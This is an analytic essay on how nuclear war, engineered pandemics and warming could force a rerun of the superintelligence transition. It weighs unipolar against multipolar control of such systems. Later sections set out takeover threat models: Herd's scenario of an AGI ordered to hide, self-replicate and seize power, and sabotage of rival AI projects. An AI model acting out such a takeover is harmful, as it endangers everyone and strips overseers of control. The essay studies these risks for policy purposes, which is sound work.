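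Some changes would continue whatever ASI did. Halstead expects seas to rise by about 75 centimetres this century on current policy and by 10 metres over 10,000 years. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, seas could rise by around five metres in a century. That would flood many major cities but would not force a rerun, since a century is long enough to move data centres and chip factories inland.

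The reader's conclusion can therefore hold even if "almost certainly solved" is too strong. To prevent another attempt, ASI only has to keep warming from helping to destroy the last aligned systems, which is much easier than restoring the old climate.

### Where the argument fails

The argument has the least bearing on climate work if AI stalls or governments pause it. Any setback would still come before ASI, so it would not add an attempt. But warming would have decades longer to build up, and a collapse could lower the odds of getting through the transition. Someone who wants a pause lasting until the 2060s therefore has more reason to support climate work than someone who expects ASI in 2030, though a pause of only a year or two makes almost no difference.

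A ban on AI after a successful transition would be worse for the reader's case. In MacAskill's scenario of a backlash against AI, warming would continue without ASI to stop it and could speed up the loss of industry. Climate change would then have contributed to any later rerun of the transition.

ASI's benefits might also spread slowly. If a few rich countries controlled it and used it mainly for their own defence and growth, poorer countries could suffer local collapses for decades after the transition. This would be a terrible failure, but aligned systems would survive in the countries that owned them. There would be another attempt at alignment only if the resulting conflicts grew into a war that destroyed those systems.

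### Coal for the next civilisation

Apart from limiting warming, climate work can affect the number of attempts by leaving easily mined coal in the ground. The first industrial societies ran on coal, much of it close to the surface. If people burn what is easiest to dig, survivors of a later collapse will have to industrialise without it. Arepo recalls that MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, puts the chance of recovery at about 95% with coal and 90% without. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to rebuild civilisation, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be at least very difficult.

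If a collapse happens, a five-point change in r matters a lot. With p and p₂ at 10%, a fall in r from 95% to 90% doubles the loss from a setback before ASI, from 4.5 points to 9, and raises the loss from one after aligned ASI from 14.5 points to 19. Leaving coal in the ground avoids these increases by making further attempts more likely. If a collapse follows a successful transition, the chance of a rerun is r, so leaving the coal raises that chance from 90% to 95%. More attempts are better here because a collapse without recovery is itself an existential catastrophe.

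The overall benefit is much smaller, because a collapse may never happen. One EA Forum commenter, assessing a plan to keep coal in the ground, assumed a 2% chance of a collapse in the relevant period and a 5% chance that industry would then never recover. Most of the 2% came from worlds where AGI is far off. Together these assumptions give a 0.1% existential risk, and any single project could remove only a small part of it.

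Short AI timelines shrink the effect further. Fossil fuels produce more than 70% of emissions, or roughly 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year based on the 2025 total. Halstead cites estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain between one and three trillion tonnes of carbon. At the present rate, people would burn 3–8% of that by 2033 and 14–43% by 2065. Coal that survivors could dig with simple tools is only part of the total, and it could run out sooner. But if ASI arrives in the 2030s and makes clean energy cheap, most of the coal will probably stay in the ground.

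Coal may also matter less to a civilisation that inherits better technology. A commenter on *fruit picking as an existential risk* points out that solar electricity is now cheaper than electricity from coal, so descendants who kept the technology might not need fossil fuels. But solar panels come from factories that need very pure silicon and reliable power, and survivors would have to build those factories first, with other shortages making the work harder. The same commenter worries more about warming, which could damage the farming that any recovery would depend on. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, survivors would face warming even if they had burned no fossil fuels themselves.

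Only some climate work leaves coal in the ground. Closing coal mines limits warming and leaves fuel for survivors of a collapse. Cutting methane or protecting forests limits warming but saves no coal, and a power station that captures its carbon dioxide still burns the fuel. The location of the remaining coal also matters for recovery. When Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapsed civilisation could industrialise again, she assumed that the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming would still have reserves.

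## Do nuclear war and engineered pandemics outlast superintelligence?

Unlike global warming, people who start wars or release pathogens can adapt to an aligned superintelligence's countermeasures. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are also the dangers MacAskill relies on most when he argues that a catastrophic setback could follow a successful AI transition. He supposes a 5% chance of such a setback from nuclear war and a 10% chance from a pandemic. Together, these figures imply about a 14.5% chance of at least one setback, which is more than the 10% he uses for q as a whole. They are therefore best read as separate illustrations.

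### MacAskill's calculation for nuclear war

Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at 0.1%. MacAskill adds the harm from a war that people survive. If there is a 5% chance that a war after ASI causes a catastrophic setback, and the rerun carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, the added risk is:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

That is five times Ord's direct estimate, and the two add up to 0.6%. Including the factor (1 − p), with p at 10%, lowers the added risk to 0.45 percentage points. MacAskill's summary puts the total at roughly 0.5–1%.

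The 5% combines the yearly chance of a large war, the number of years after ASI in which one could happen, and the share of such wars that would destroy every aligned system and the industry needed to rebuild them. MacAskill doesn't estimate these separately, but there is evidence on each.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and missiles and aircraft carried 4,012, including 2,100–2,200 on missiles on high alert. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The estimate for military stockpiles rose by about 130 in a year, partly because Kristensen and Korda reassessed Russia's forces.

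The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes these estimates, expects the world total to start rising soon. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Even if it has 1,000 by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States'. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said the government would stop publishing the arsenal's size.

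New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. On 19 November in Shenzhen, he and the Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but negotiations have not begun. The same three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, which has produced no tangible results on arms control. In May, a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

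If ASI arrives in the next few years, there will probably be no treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals at the time. The end of New START also stopped the official declarations that researchers used to check their estimates of those arsenals.

### How likely is a large nuclear war?

In January 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. Grilo, the EA Forum writer who considers extinction from nuclear war extremely unlikely, converts this to 1.3% a year. That is close to the historical rate, since nuclear weapons were used in war in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023.

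Most of these wars would be far too small to end industrial civilisation. The forecasters thought that if a detonation killed anyone, there was a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations before 2050 and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. Combining the forecasts gives a yearly chance of about 0.46% for a war with more than 100 detonations and about 0.12% for one with more than 1,000. The first figure is close to the 0.5% in Aldred's example.

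The table shows how the larger kind of war would contribute to q, assuming that the yearly chance stays the same after ASI.

| Dangerous period after ASI | Chance of a war with over 1,000 detonations | Contribution to q if 1 in 10 such wars forces a rerun | If half do | If all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 25 years | 3.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 50 years | 6.0% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
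| 100 years | 11.7% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 11.7% |

About five in six of these wars would have to force a rerun to reach MacAskill's 5% within 50 years. Smaller wars could also force a rerun. If only wars with more than 100 detonations could do so, about one in four of them would have to.

### Would the smoke cause a famine?

Blast and fire alone would probably not set the whole world back a century. Grilo cites an estimate that a Russian first strike could destroy at most about 65,000 square kilometres, or 3.4% of the world's urban land. An attacker might target data centres and chip factories, but a worldwide collapse would more plausibly begin with hunger.

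According to the theory of nuclear winter, a nuclear war could cause hunger far from any target. Burning cities produce soot, and very intense fires can lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which helps keep it aloft for years. The ground below gets darker, colder and drier, and harvests fail.

The best-known food studies start in the middle of this chain, with an assumed amount of soot already in the air. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) considers six scenarios, with between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. It estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. CBS News' *Nuclear war between the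 U.S. and Russia* reports that the largest scenario involves 4,400 weapons and kills 360 million people directly, so starvation accounts for most of the deaths. Newer work often assumes the same amounts of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates additional deaths from skin cancer using climate results from earlier simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes.

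How food is shared matters a great deal in the middle scenarios. If people shared all food equally, ate the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home, 47 million tonnes of soot would still leave 2,380 kilocalories per person per day in the second year, more than the 1,910 that people need on average. With 150 million tonnes, there would be 1,080. Grilo interpolates between these results and finds that world food production becomes too small to feed everyone at about 84 million tonnes.

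Xia and colleagues conclude that measures such as reducing food waste would help only a little. But they leave out many ways of adapting, including switching to hardier crops, building greenhouses and growing seaweed. Preliminary results from ALLFED suggest that rationing stored food, cutting waste and no longer feeding crops to animals or turning them into fuel could triple the calorie supply in the worst scenario, even without trade. However, neither analysis includes the failure of power grids and transport, which could stop food from reaching people.

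The main scientific dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner (2018) modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan in more detail than earlier studies had. In these simulations, most of the soot stayed low enough for weather to remove it, and global temperature changed only slightly and briefly. Critics reply that the simulated fire spread along a line, like a forest fire, whereas the Hiroshima fire started in many places at once and became much more intense. They add that the model used a suburb of Atlanta as its typical target, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and assumed winds too strong for a firestorm. After adjusting both camps' results to make them comparable, Grilo finds that their estimates of soot in the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive power differ by a factor of nearly 70.

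Averaging such estimates may be a mistake. A commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* argues that the outcome depends on whether firestorms form. About 100 firestorms could be enough for a serious nuclear winter, but much less soot rises without them. Nagasaki had no firestorm, so some detonations in a future war would probably not cause one. On this view, researchers should estimate how many firestorms a war would start, then calculate the soot from them.

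The US Congress requested the latest official review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), but it did not settle the matter. The review included no new modelling, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The committee found especially large uncertainties in how cities would burn and how societies would respond to the shock, and it called for a coordinated comparison of models. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that existing studies largely agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the world, but disagree about how much would get there.

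University scientists and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly disputed them. Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped the disagreement, since severe effects would make a first strike less credible as a policy. Such interests would be a reason to check both sides' work independently, but they wouldn't settle whose fire model is right. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

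### How often would a war set technology back a century?

The scenario with 5 billion deaths uses more weapons than the 4,012 warheads now deployed on missiles and aircraft worldwide. The National Academies committee thinks countries would be more likely to use around half their arsenals than all of them, and the largest of its proposed scenarios has 2,000 warheads. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, below Grilo's threshold of 84 million. The true figure could be higher, because a smaller war might still hit the densest cities, or far lower if Reisner is right about the fires.

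Even the worst famine in these studies would leave about 3 billion people alive, roughly as many as in 1960. Many would live in the Southern Hemisphere, where MacAskill also expects the mildest effects. In the simulations by Xia and colleagues, Australia's combined output of major crops and fish in the second year is higher than normal, by 24% in the worst scenario. Australia would still be affected, though. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulated war in which the climatic effects last about six years and around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually falls in the Southern Hemisphere.

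A country with enough food could still lose advanced technology. Australia, for example, imports its advanced chips, and if cut off from suppliers it could run its existing computers only until they wore out. But survivors would have years to start making simpler chips, with help from engineers, libraries and possibly aligned AI. Losing a century of technology would require both mass death in the countries at war and a long failure of trade and industry elsewhere.

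With today's arsenals, the assumption that one large war in ten would force a rerun is therefore easier to defend than the assumption that nearly all would. Over 50 dangerous years, the one-in-ten assumption contributes 0.6% to q and adds 0.06 points of existential risk, somewhat less than Ord's direct 0.1%. If half of such wars forced a rerun, the added risk would be 0.3 points. MacAskill's 5% requires a further assumption, such as a dangerous period of about a century or a large change in the weapons.

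### What advanced AI could do to nuclear risk

MacAskill considers a civilisation-ending nuclear war much more likely if an AI-driven arms race has greatly expanded stockpiles first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that if robots and AI made world industry many times larger, states could build many times more warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a full-scale war with today's arsenals is unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that one with arsenals orders of magnitude larger would be much more likely to. Growth of that size has happened before, when the destructive power of the world's explosives increased about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s.

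AI could also help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which countries rely on to strike back after a surprise attack. A government that feared losing these forces might build more weapons, put its weapons on higher alert or plan to launch at the first warning, all of which would make an accidental war more likely.

Missile defence could reduce or increase the danger. A system that shot down a few missiles could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a small nuclear power from killing millions. But a state with a nearly perfect defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a rival who saw such a defence coming might attack before it was ready. Even a defence that doesn't work well could encourage rivals to build more missiles, because they have to plan for the possibility that it works. The United States is planning a system called Golden Dome, at an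 estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

AI could reduce the danger most directly by improving warning of attacks. With more than 2,000 warheads on high alert, leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a reported attack is real. AI that compared many kinds of sensor data could rule out false alarms sooner and give leaders more of that time to decide. AI could just as easily speed up a crisis if governments used it to choose responses faster than people could check them. Kristensen and Korda report that observers assume nuclear command systems currently use AI mainly for tasks such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for launch decisions.

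AI is also promising for verifying arms control. It could search satellite images for new silos or monitor a dismantling site without revealing how the warheads work, which would partly replace the information New START once provided. Governments would first have to reach a meaningful arms control agreement.

These effects could greatly change how much nuclear war contributes to q. Suppose AI halved the yearly chance of a war with more than 1,000 detonations, and one such war in ten would force a rerun. Nuclear war would then contribute 0.3% to q over 50 years. If AI instead doubled the yearly chance, and larger arsenals meant that half of such wars would force a rerun, the contribution would be 5.9%. MacAskill's 5% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a world that has had a nuclear arms race after ASI, but high for a world with arsenals like today's. Which of these worlds is likelier depends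 partly on how rival holders of ASI would deter or pre-empt one another.

### Why a pandemic might cause a collapse

An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that someone has deliberately altered. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that such a pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe this century, far higher than his estimate for nuclear war.

MacAskill thinks collapse is much more likely than extinction. He expects even the worst engineered pandemic to kill a vast number of people and destroy societies without killing everyone. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach remote islands, Antarctic research stations and submarine crews, and kill even people with rare genetic resistance. The descendants of almost any surviving group could eventually rebuild. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute also thought extinction was less likely than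 mass death. Experts gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 0.8% and 0.01%.

For the harm from reruns, MacAskill supposes that a pandemic has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic setback after ASI and that the rerun again carries a 10% risk:

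0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or one percentage point

This is twice what nuclear war adds in his example. Relative to Ord's estimates, though, the rerun argument raises the total for pandemics by only about 30%, while it makes the total for nuclear war six times as high.

A catastrophe can kill a large share of the population without setting technology back as far. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, yet Europeans did not lose a century of technology. Their economy was much simpler, though, and most of its skills were spread across many villages, whereas modern chipmaking depends on a few specialists and on suppliers around the world. Still, a pandemic that killed half of humanity would leave about 4 billion people, roughly as many as in 1974, with every factory and library intact.

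Pandemics can stop industry without killing most workers. If power station staff stay home for fear of infection, the grid can fail, and then water, food and medicine become scarce. People could restart most industry after a few months, but after several years without maintenance, much of the equipment would be ruined. Robots, which can't catch diseases, would make such a long breakdown less likely.

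Setting the whole world back a century would therefore probably take a very large number of deaths, perhaps most of humanity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a single release could kill that many if people had made no substantial preparations. The 10% has to reflect both the chance of a pandemic this severe and the chance of preparations that might stop it.

### What do forecasters expect from AI and pandemics?

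The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025). Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

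Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but tests run for the study suggested that a model released in April 2025 already had. So the higher estimate applied when the study appeared, unless the safeguards were in place.

The table converts these yearly chances into 50-year chances and shows how many of the epidemics would have to force a rerun to produce MacAskill's 10%.

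| Situation | Yearly chance | Chance over 50 years | Share that would have to force a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capability | 0.3% | 14% | 72% |
| With the capability and strong safeguards | 0.4% | 18% | 55% |
| With the capability, without the safeguards | 1.5% | 53% | 19% |

Even the last share is much too high for epidemics of this size. Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people, 70 times the study's threshold, and did not set technology back. If one epidemic in a hundred forced a rerun, the contribution to q would be about 0.5% in the worst row, and the added existential risk would be 0.05 percentage points, a twentieth of MacAskill's estimate.

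Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also disagreed with MacAskill about which danger is greater. The experts gave nuclear war an 8% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 4%, both well above their figures for engineered pathogens. But they made these forecasts before the recent advances in AI, and the 2025 study suggests that such advances could multiply pandemic risk by five.

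MacAskill's 10% therefore can't rest on present risks. It requires ASI, or the science ASI produces, to give many more people far more destructive capability. This would matter even if almost nobody wanted to cause a pandemic. If a million people could cause one, and each had a one in ten million chance of trying in a given year, the world would face an attempt about once a decade. By contrast, only nine states have nuclear weapons, each has territory to lose, and making the weapons requires materials that are hard to obtain and easy to detect.

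How many people get the capability depends on who has access to the most advanced AI systems and what those systems refuse to do. The world could be safer than it is today if a few companies run ASI on guarded computers. If anyone can download such a system and remove its safeguards, as Nielsen fears, the yearly risk could rise far above 1.5%.

### How quickly can defences be ready?

A dangerous AI model can spread around the world in a day because people only have to copy it. Defences take longer because people have to make, test and distribute physical things. For Covid-19 vaccines, testing and distribution took the most time. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but no country authorised a vaccine that had completed large trials until December. By the end of 2021, almost three fifths of the world's population had received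 at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

Better AI would speed up vaccine design, which was already the fastest step. It might also shorten trials by predicting which candidates will fail, and robots could build vaccine plants faster. But regulators would still need evidence that a vaccine was safe, and trucks would still have to deliver it. So a superintelligence that could design a perfect vaccine in an hour might save only a few weeks unless people had already sped up testing, approval, manufacturing and delivery.

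A fast outbreak could be over before such a vaccine arrived. Going from 100 infections to the whole world population takes about 26 doublings. If infections doubled every three days, roughly as Covid-19 did in several countries in March 2020, this would take less than 80 days. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, so this calculation exaggerates the speed. If protective measures lengthened the doubling time to ten days, the same growth would take almost nine months, leaving much more time for a vaccine.

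The physical defences that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, reduce transmission of many diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet, so people can put them in place before an attack. They also protect essential workers while a vaccine is being developed. If power station crews can go to work safely, a deadly pandemic is less likely to cause a collapse.

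A defence plan should therefore be judged by how much of it is in place when ASI arrives. Buildings last for decades, and owners normally replace ventilation systems slowly. If a country needed ten years to protect its hospitals, power stations and data centres, and dangerous capability spread two years after ASI, starting when ASI arrived would leave eight years of exposure. Starting in 2026 would remove some or all of that exposure. Robots could later make the work much faster, but people planning to use a pathogen might attack before then.

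### Which defences need rivals to agree?

Since one surviving aligned ASI is enough to prevent a rerun, it helps to distinguish defences that a single competent government or company could build from those that depend on its rivals.

| Defence | Mainly against | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, clean indoor air, early detection | Pandemics | One country, for its own people |
| Isolated crews for power, chips and data centres | Pandemics | One country or company |
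| Screening DNA orders, restricting dangerous AI models | Pandemics | Nearly every supplier and developer |
| Food reserves, data centres far from likely targets | Nuclear war | One country, preferably outside the war |
| Better warning, fewer missiles on high alert | Nuclear war | One nuclear power can start, but it is safer if rivals follow |
| Missile defence | Nuclear war | One country can build it, but rivals may respond with more weapons |
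| Limits on warheads, with inspections | Nuclear war | All the major nuclear powers |

One competent country could do a great deal about pandemics. If it kept its power stations, chip factories and data centres open during one, aligned ASI would survive there and could help everyone else recover. This would not threaten anyone, so rivals would have no reason to prevent it and might copy it. Preventing every release is much harder, because one careless supplier or one unguarded model can be enough to cause one.

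In a nuclear war, the countries best able to maintain ASI would also be among the most likely targets. They could keep spare systems in a distant neutral country, but they might not trust anyone else with their most powerful technology. Strengthening their own defences could also make rivals feel less secure. To reduce the risk of war, they need rivals to accept limits and allow checks. The Arms Control Association proposes that the five main nuclear powers begin by freezing the size of their forces, which would at least stop an arms race from getting worse before ASI arrives.

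This difference depends on who makes the pathogens. If states developed them as weapons, each would worry about secret programmes elsewhere, and one state's defences might look like preparation for an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but it has no inspection system. AI could make inspections easier by finding suspicious patterns in purchases and shipments, though laboratories that do dangerous work often look much like those that make vaccines.

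## How does the number of powers holding superintelligence change the answer?

In a unipolar world, one power or coalition controls the most capable AI, while in a multipolar world several competing powers do. Many defences against nuclear war require rivals to accept limits and inspections, which would be less of an obstacle in a unipolar world. MacAskill thinks the risk of having to repeat the AI transition is a modest reason to prefer a unipolar world.

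He imagines a broadly trusted coalition that controls the leading AI system and a large share of the world's military force. Fewer independent powers could start a global war. The coalition could also coordinate defences against pandemics, reduce nuclear risk and retire dangerous technologies once nobody needed them. Several armed rivals would have more ways to cause a setback, such as a war fought with AI or an arms race in biological weapons. So q, the probability of a setback after a successful transition, should be lower in the unipolar world.

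### How much is a lower q worth?

Suppose p is 10% and p₂ is 20%. If q is 15% in a multipolar world, reruns add 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 2.7 percentage points of existential risk. If q is 5% in a unipolar world, they add 0.9 points. The unipolar world then has lower existential risk overall only if it brings less than 1.8 points of extra risk from tyranny, AI takeover or lock-in, in which one set of rulers or values becomes permanent.

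Since 90% of first attempts succeed in this example, 1.8 points corresponds to only a 2% chance that a successful transition leads to permanent tyranny. If p₂ were 10%, a 1% chance would cancel the benefit. Allowing for a 5% chance that civilisation never recovers from a setback raises the 2% only to 2.4%. A small chance of permanent tyranny can outweigh a much larger chance of a setback because most civilisations that suffer a setback would recover and get through the rerun.

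A fall in q from 15% to 5% may also be too optimistic. MacAskill's illustrative figures for nuclear war and pandemics combine to about 14.5%. Eliminating nuclear war would still leave the 10% from pandemics, so it would save only 0.8 points. To bring q down to 5%, the sole power would also have to halve the pandemic risk, but terrorists or careless laboratories can release a pathogen even without great-power rivalry.

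A state that controlled all the superintelligence wouldn't necessarily become the only nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that superintelligence is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A first strike would disarm a well-prepared enemy only if an enormous number of things went right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If missile defences became very good, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons. Unless AI could do that, the sole holder of superintelligence would still have to persuade the other nuclear states to disarm.

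### Could a bid for sole control start a war?

A power that tries to gain sole control of ASI could provoke the kind of war that sole control is supposed to prevent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that rivals of the United States might attack before its ASI was ready, even at the risk of nuclear war. They might do so if they feared that ASI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage (the ability to get its way in every area indefinitely) and that the United States would use this advantage to end their existence as independent states.

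Some people in Washington are already considering such attacks. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, urged the US government to study ways to stop China from reaching AGI first, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that such strikes would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Iran had already bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March.

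Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any serious bid for sole control, but *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, though states are more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly than to stop one. A war to stop a monopoly would come before ASI and add no attempt at alignment. But a state that already had aligned ASI might attack a rival that was catching up, and that war could force a rerun. A monopoly that others expect to end soon could therefore raise q.

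With p at 10%, p₂ at 20% and r at 95%, a setback before ASI means a loss of 14 percentage points. Lowering q from 15% to 5% gains about 2.2 points if the calculation includes the chance of never recovering. A bid for sole control would therefore lose more than it gained if it had more than about a 15% chance of causing a war that set technology back a century. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the chance is probably lower.

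Racing for a monopoly could do as much harm even without causing a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to ASI also makes it more likely that developers lose control of their systems and that liberal democracy suffers. Brundage, in the same volume as Fearon's paper, says competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. If the bid for sole control raised p from 10% to 12%, total risk would be 12.9%, slightly higher than the multipolar world's 12.7%. A multipolar world can also involve a race, so only the racing that the bid adds counts against it.

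Rivals' beliefs matter as much as what AI can do. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. A government that gave each of these claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of the outcome it feared most at one in eight. Fairly modest reassurance might then prevent an attack.

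### Would a single power be safer to live under?

One reader of MacAskill's draft doubted that a unipolar world would be more peaceful internally. Governments may treat their people better partly because they need popular support against foreign enemies. A world government would have no such enemies, so its rulers might exploit people more, which could lead to unrest.

A rebellion or civil war would be especially dangerous if it reached every data centre running aligned ASI. If several powers held ASI, one that stayed out of a war might preserve its systems and so prevent a rerun. A sole power could keep copies in many places, but the same political breakdown might affect all of them. A sole power could also use AI to watch its citizens and put down revolts early, which would lower q but also make a tyranny much harder to end.

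The same reader suggested that a single dominant AI might be more likely to turn against humans. Rival AIs could have a reason to keep people as partners in their competition. This would protect people only while they had something useful to offer, which may not be long once AI and robots can do almost all work. It also matters mainly if alignment has failed, since aligned AIs wouldn't need a strategic reason to spare people. Competition could also make a gradual loss of control more likely, because a government that kept humans in charge would make decisions more slowly and might fall behind one that did not.

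### Herd's argument that aligned AI could still end in disaster

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd makes the strongest case against a multipolar world, where many actors hold AI. Herd expects developers to align the first AGIs to follow orders, because people who run AI projects like having power and because following instructions is probably an easier goal to train than caring about humanity's values.

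The first group with AGI could try to stop everyone else from building it, which Herd calls a "pivotal act". If AI is improving fairly slowly, the group would have to hack rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. If they failed or didn't try, more groups would get AGIs capable of improving themselves. Eventually someone would order one to hide, build self-copying factories and develop weapons until it could take over. Herd thinks the first to do this would probably win and would probably be someone ruthless, because better people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

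Such an attack could lead to another attempt at alignment only if the fighting destroyed every aligned system. If the attacker won and kept a working AI that obeyed orders, the result could be a permanent dictatorship. Herd's scenario therefore raises both q and the risk of tyranny in a multipolar world. A unipolar world could then have more than 1.8 points of risk from tyranny and still be safer than a multipolar one.

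The number of holders matters because each one could start a disaster on this scale. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance a year of doing so.

| Holders of ASI | Chance of disaster within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and holders might deter or provoke one another's attacks. But if anyone can obtain such a system, even a tiny yearly risk from each holder adds up to a near certainty.

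One commenter on Herd's post objected that if the first attack is likely to win, the first group with AGI should also be able to carry out a pivotal act. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would allow both, but replied that a pivotal act could still be bloody and that responsible people might put it off until someone worse acted.

Another commenter noted that defenders could also build self-copying factories, and would usually start with far more resources than an attacker in hiding. Herd worries that the worst people would start building them first, and that releasing energy is easier than building something to withstand it. Neither side of this debate had good evidence about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. A third commenter, who considered this question decisive, was astonished to know of no literature on it.

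Everyone involved would also have superhuman advisers, which should tell them if fighting was likely to end in disaster and cooperation was better for most of them. Promising each holder a share of rapidly growing wealth would strengthen the case for cooperation. Herd agreed that this could stabilise relations among a few holders, but not if angry teenagers and other malcontents also had AGI.

Treaties could keep the number of holders small. One commenter proposed chips that would work only with regular certificates from an international body. Herd doubted that such chips would resist a skilled government that physically possessed them, and thought better algorithms might soon make AGI possible on existing hardware.

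After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could survive with a handful of ASIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely without new ways to coordinate. Herd hopes the first group with AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely. This would be an attempt to create a unipolar world, so other powers would need to trust the group enough not to attack it first.

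### How could several AI powers avoid war?

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter such bids. The proposal also includes inspections and a joint off-switch, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last forever.

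Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. There is also no clear point at which an attack would be justified, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, adds that governments would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably.

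Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn these threats into stable deterrence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more optimistic than Arnold about China's ability to observe US projects, because it expects American security to be too weak to prevent this. But many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so they could see the evidence and still misjudge it. Weak security could also help spies steal the systems, which would increase the number of powers that hold them.

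MAIM matters for q mainly if states keep their ability to disable one another's AI after a successful transition. A full exchange of sabotage could then leave the world with no working aligned ASI, even if few people died. Rebuilding might take years rather than centuries, and the researchers would still be alive, so a rerun should be less dangerous than one after a nuclear war. MAIM could reduce the risk of one power seizing control, but it would keep q higher than a peaceful monopoly would.

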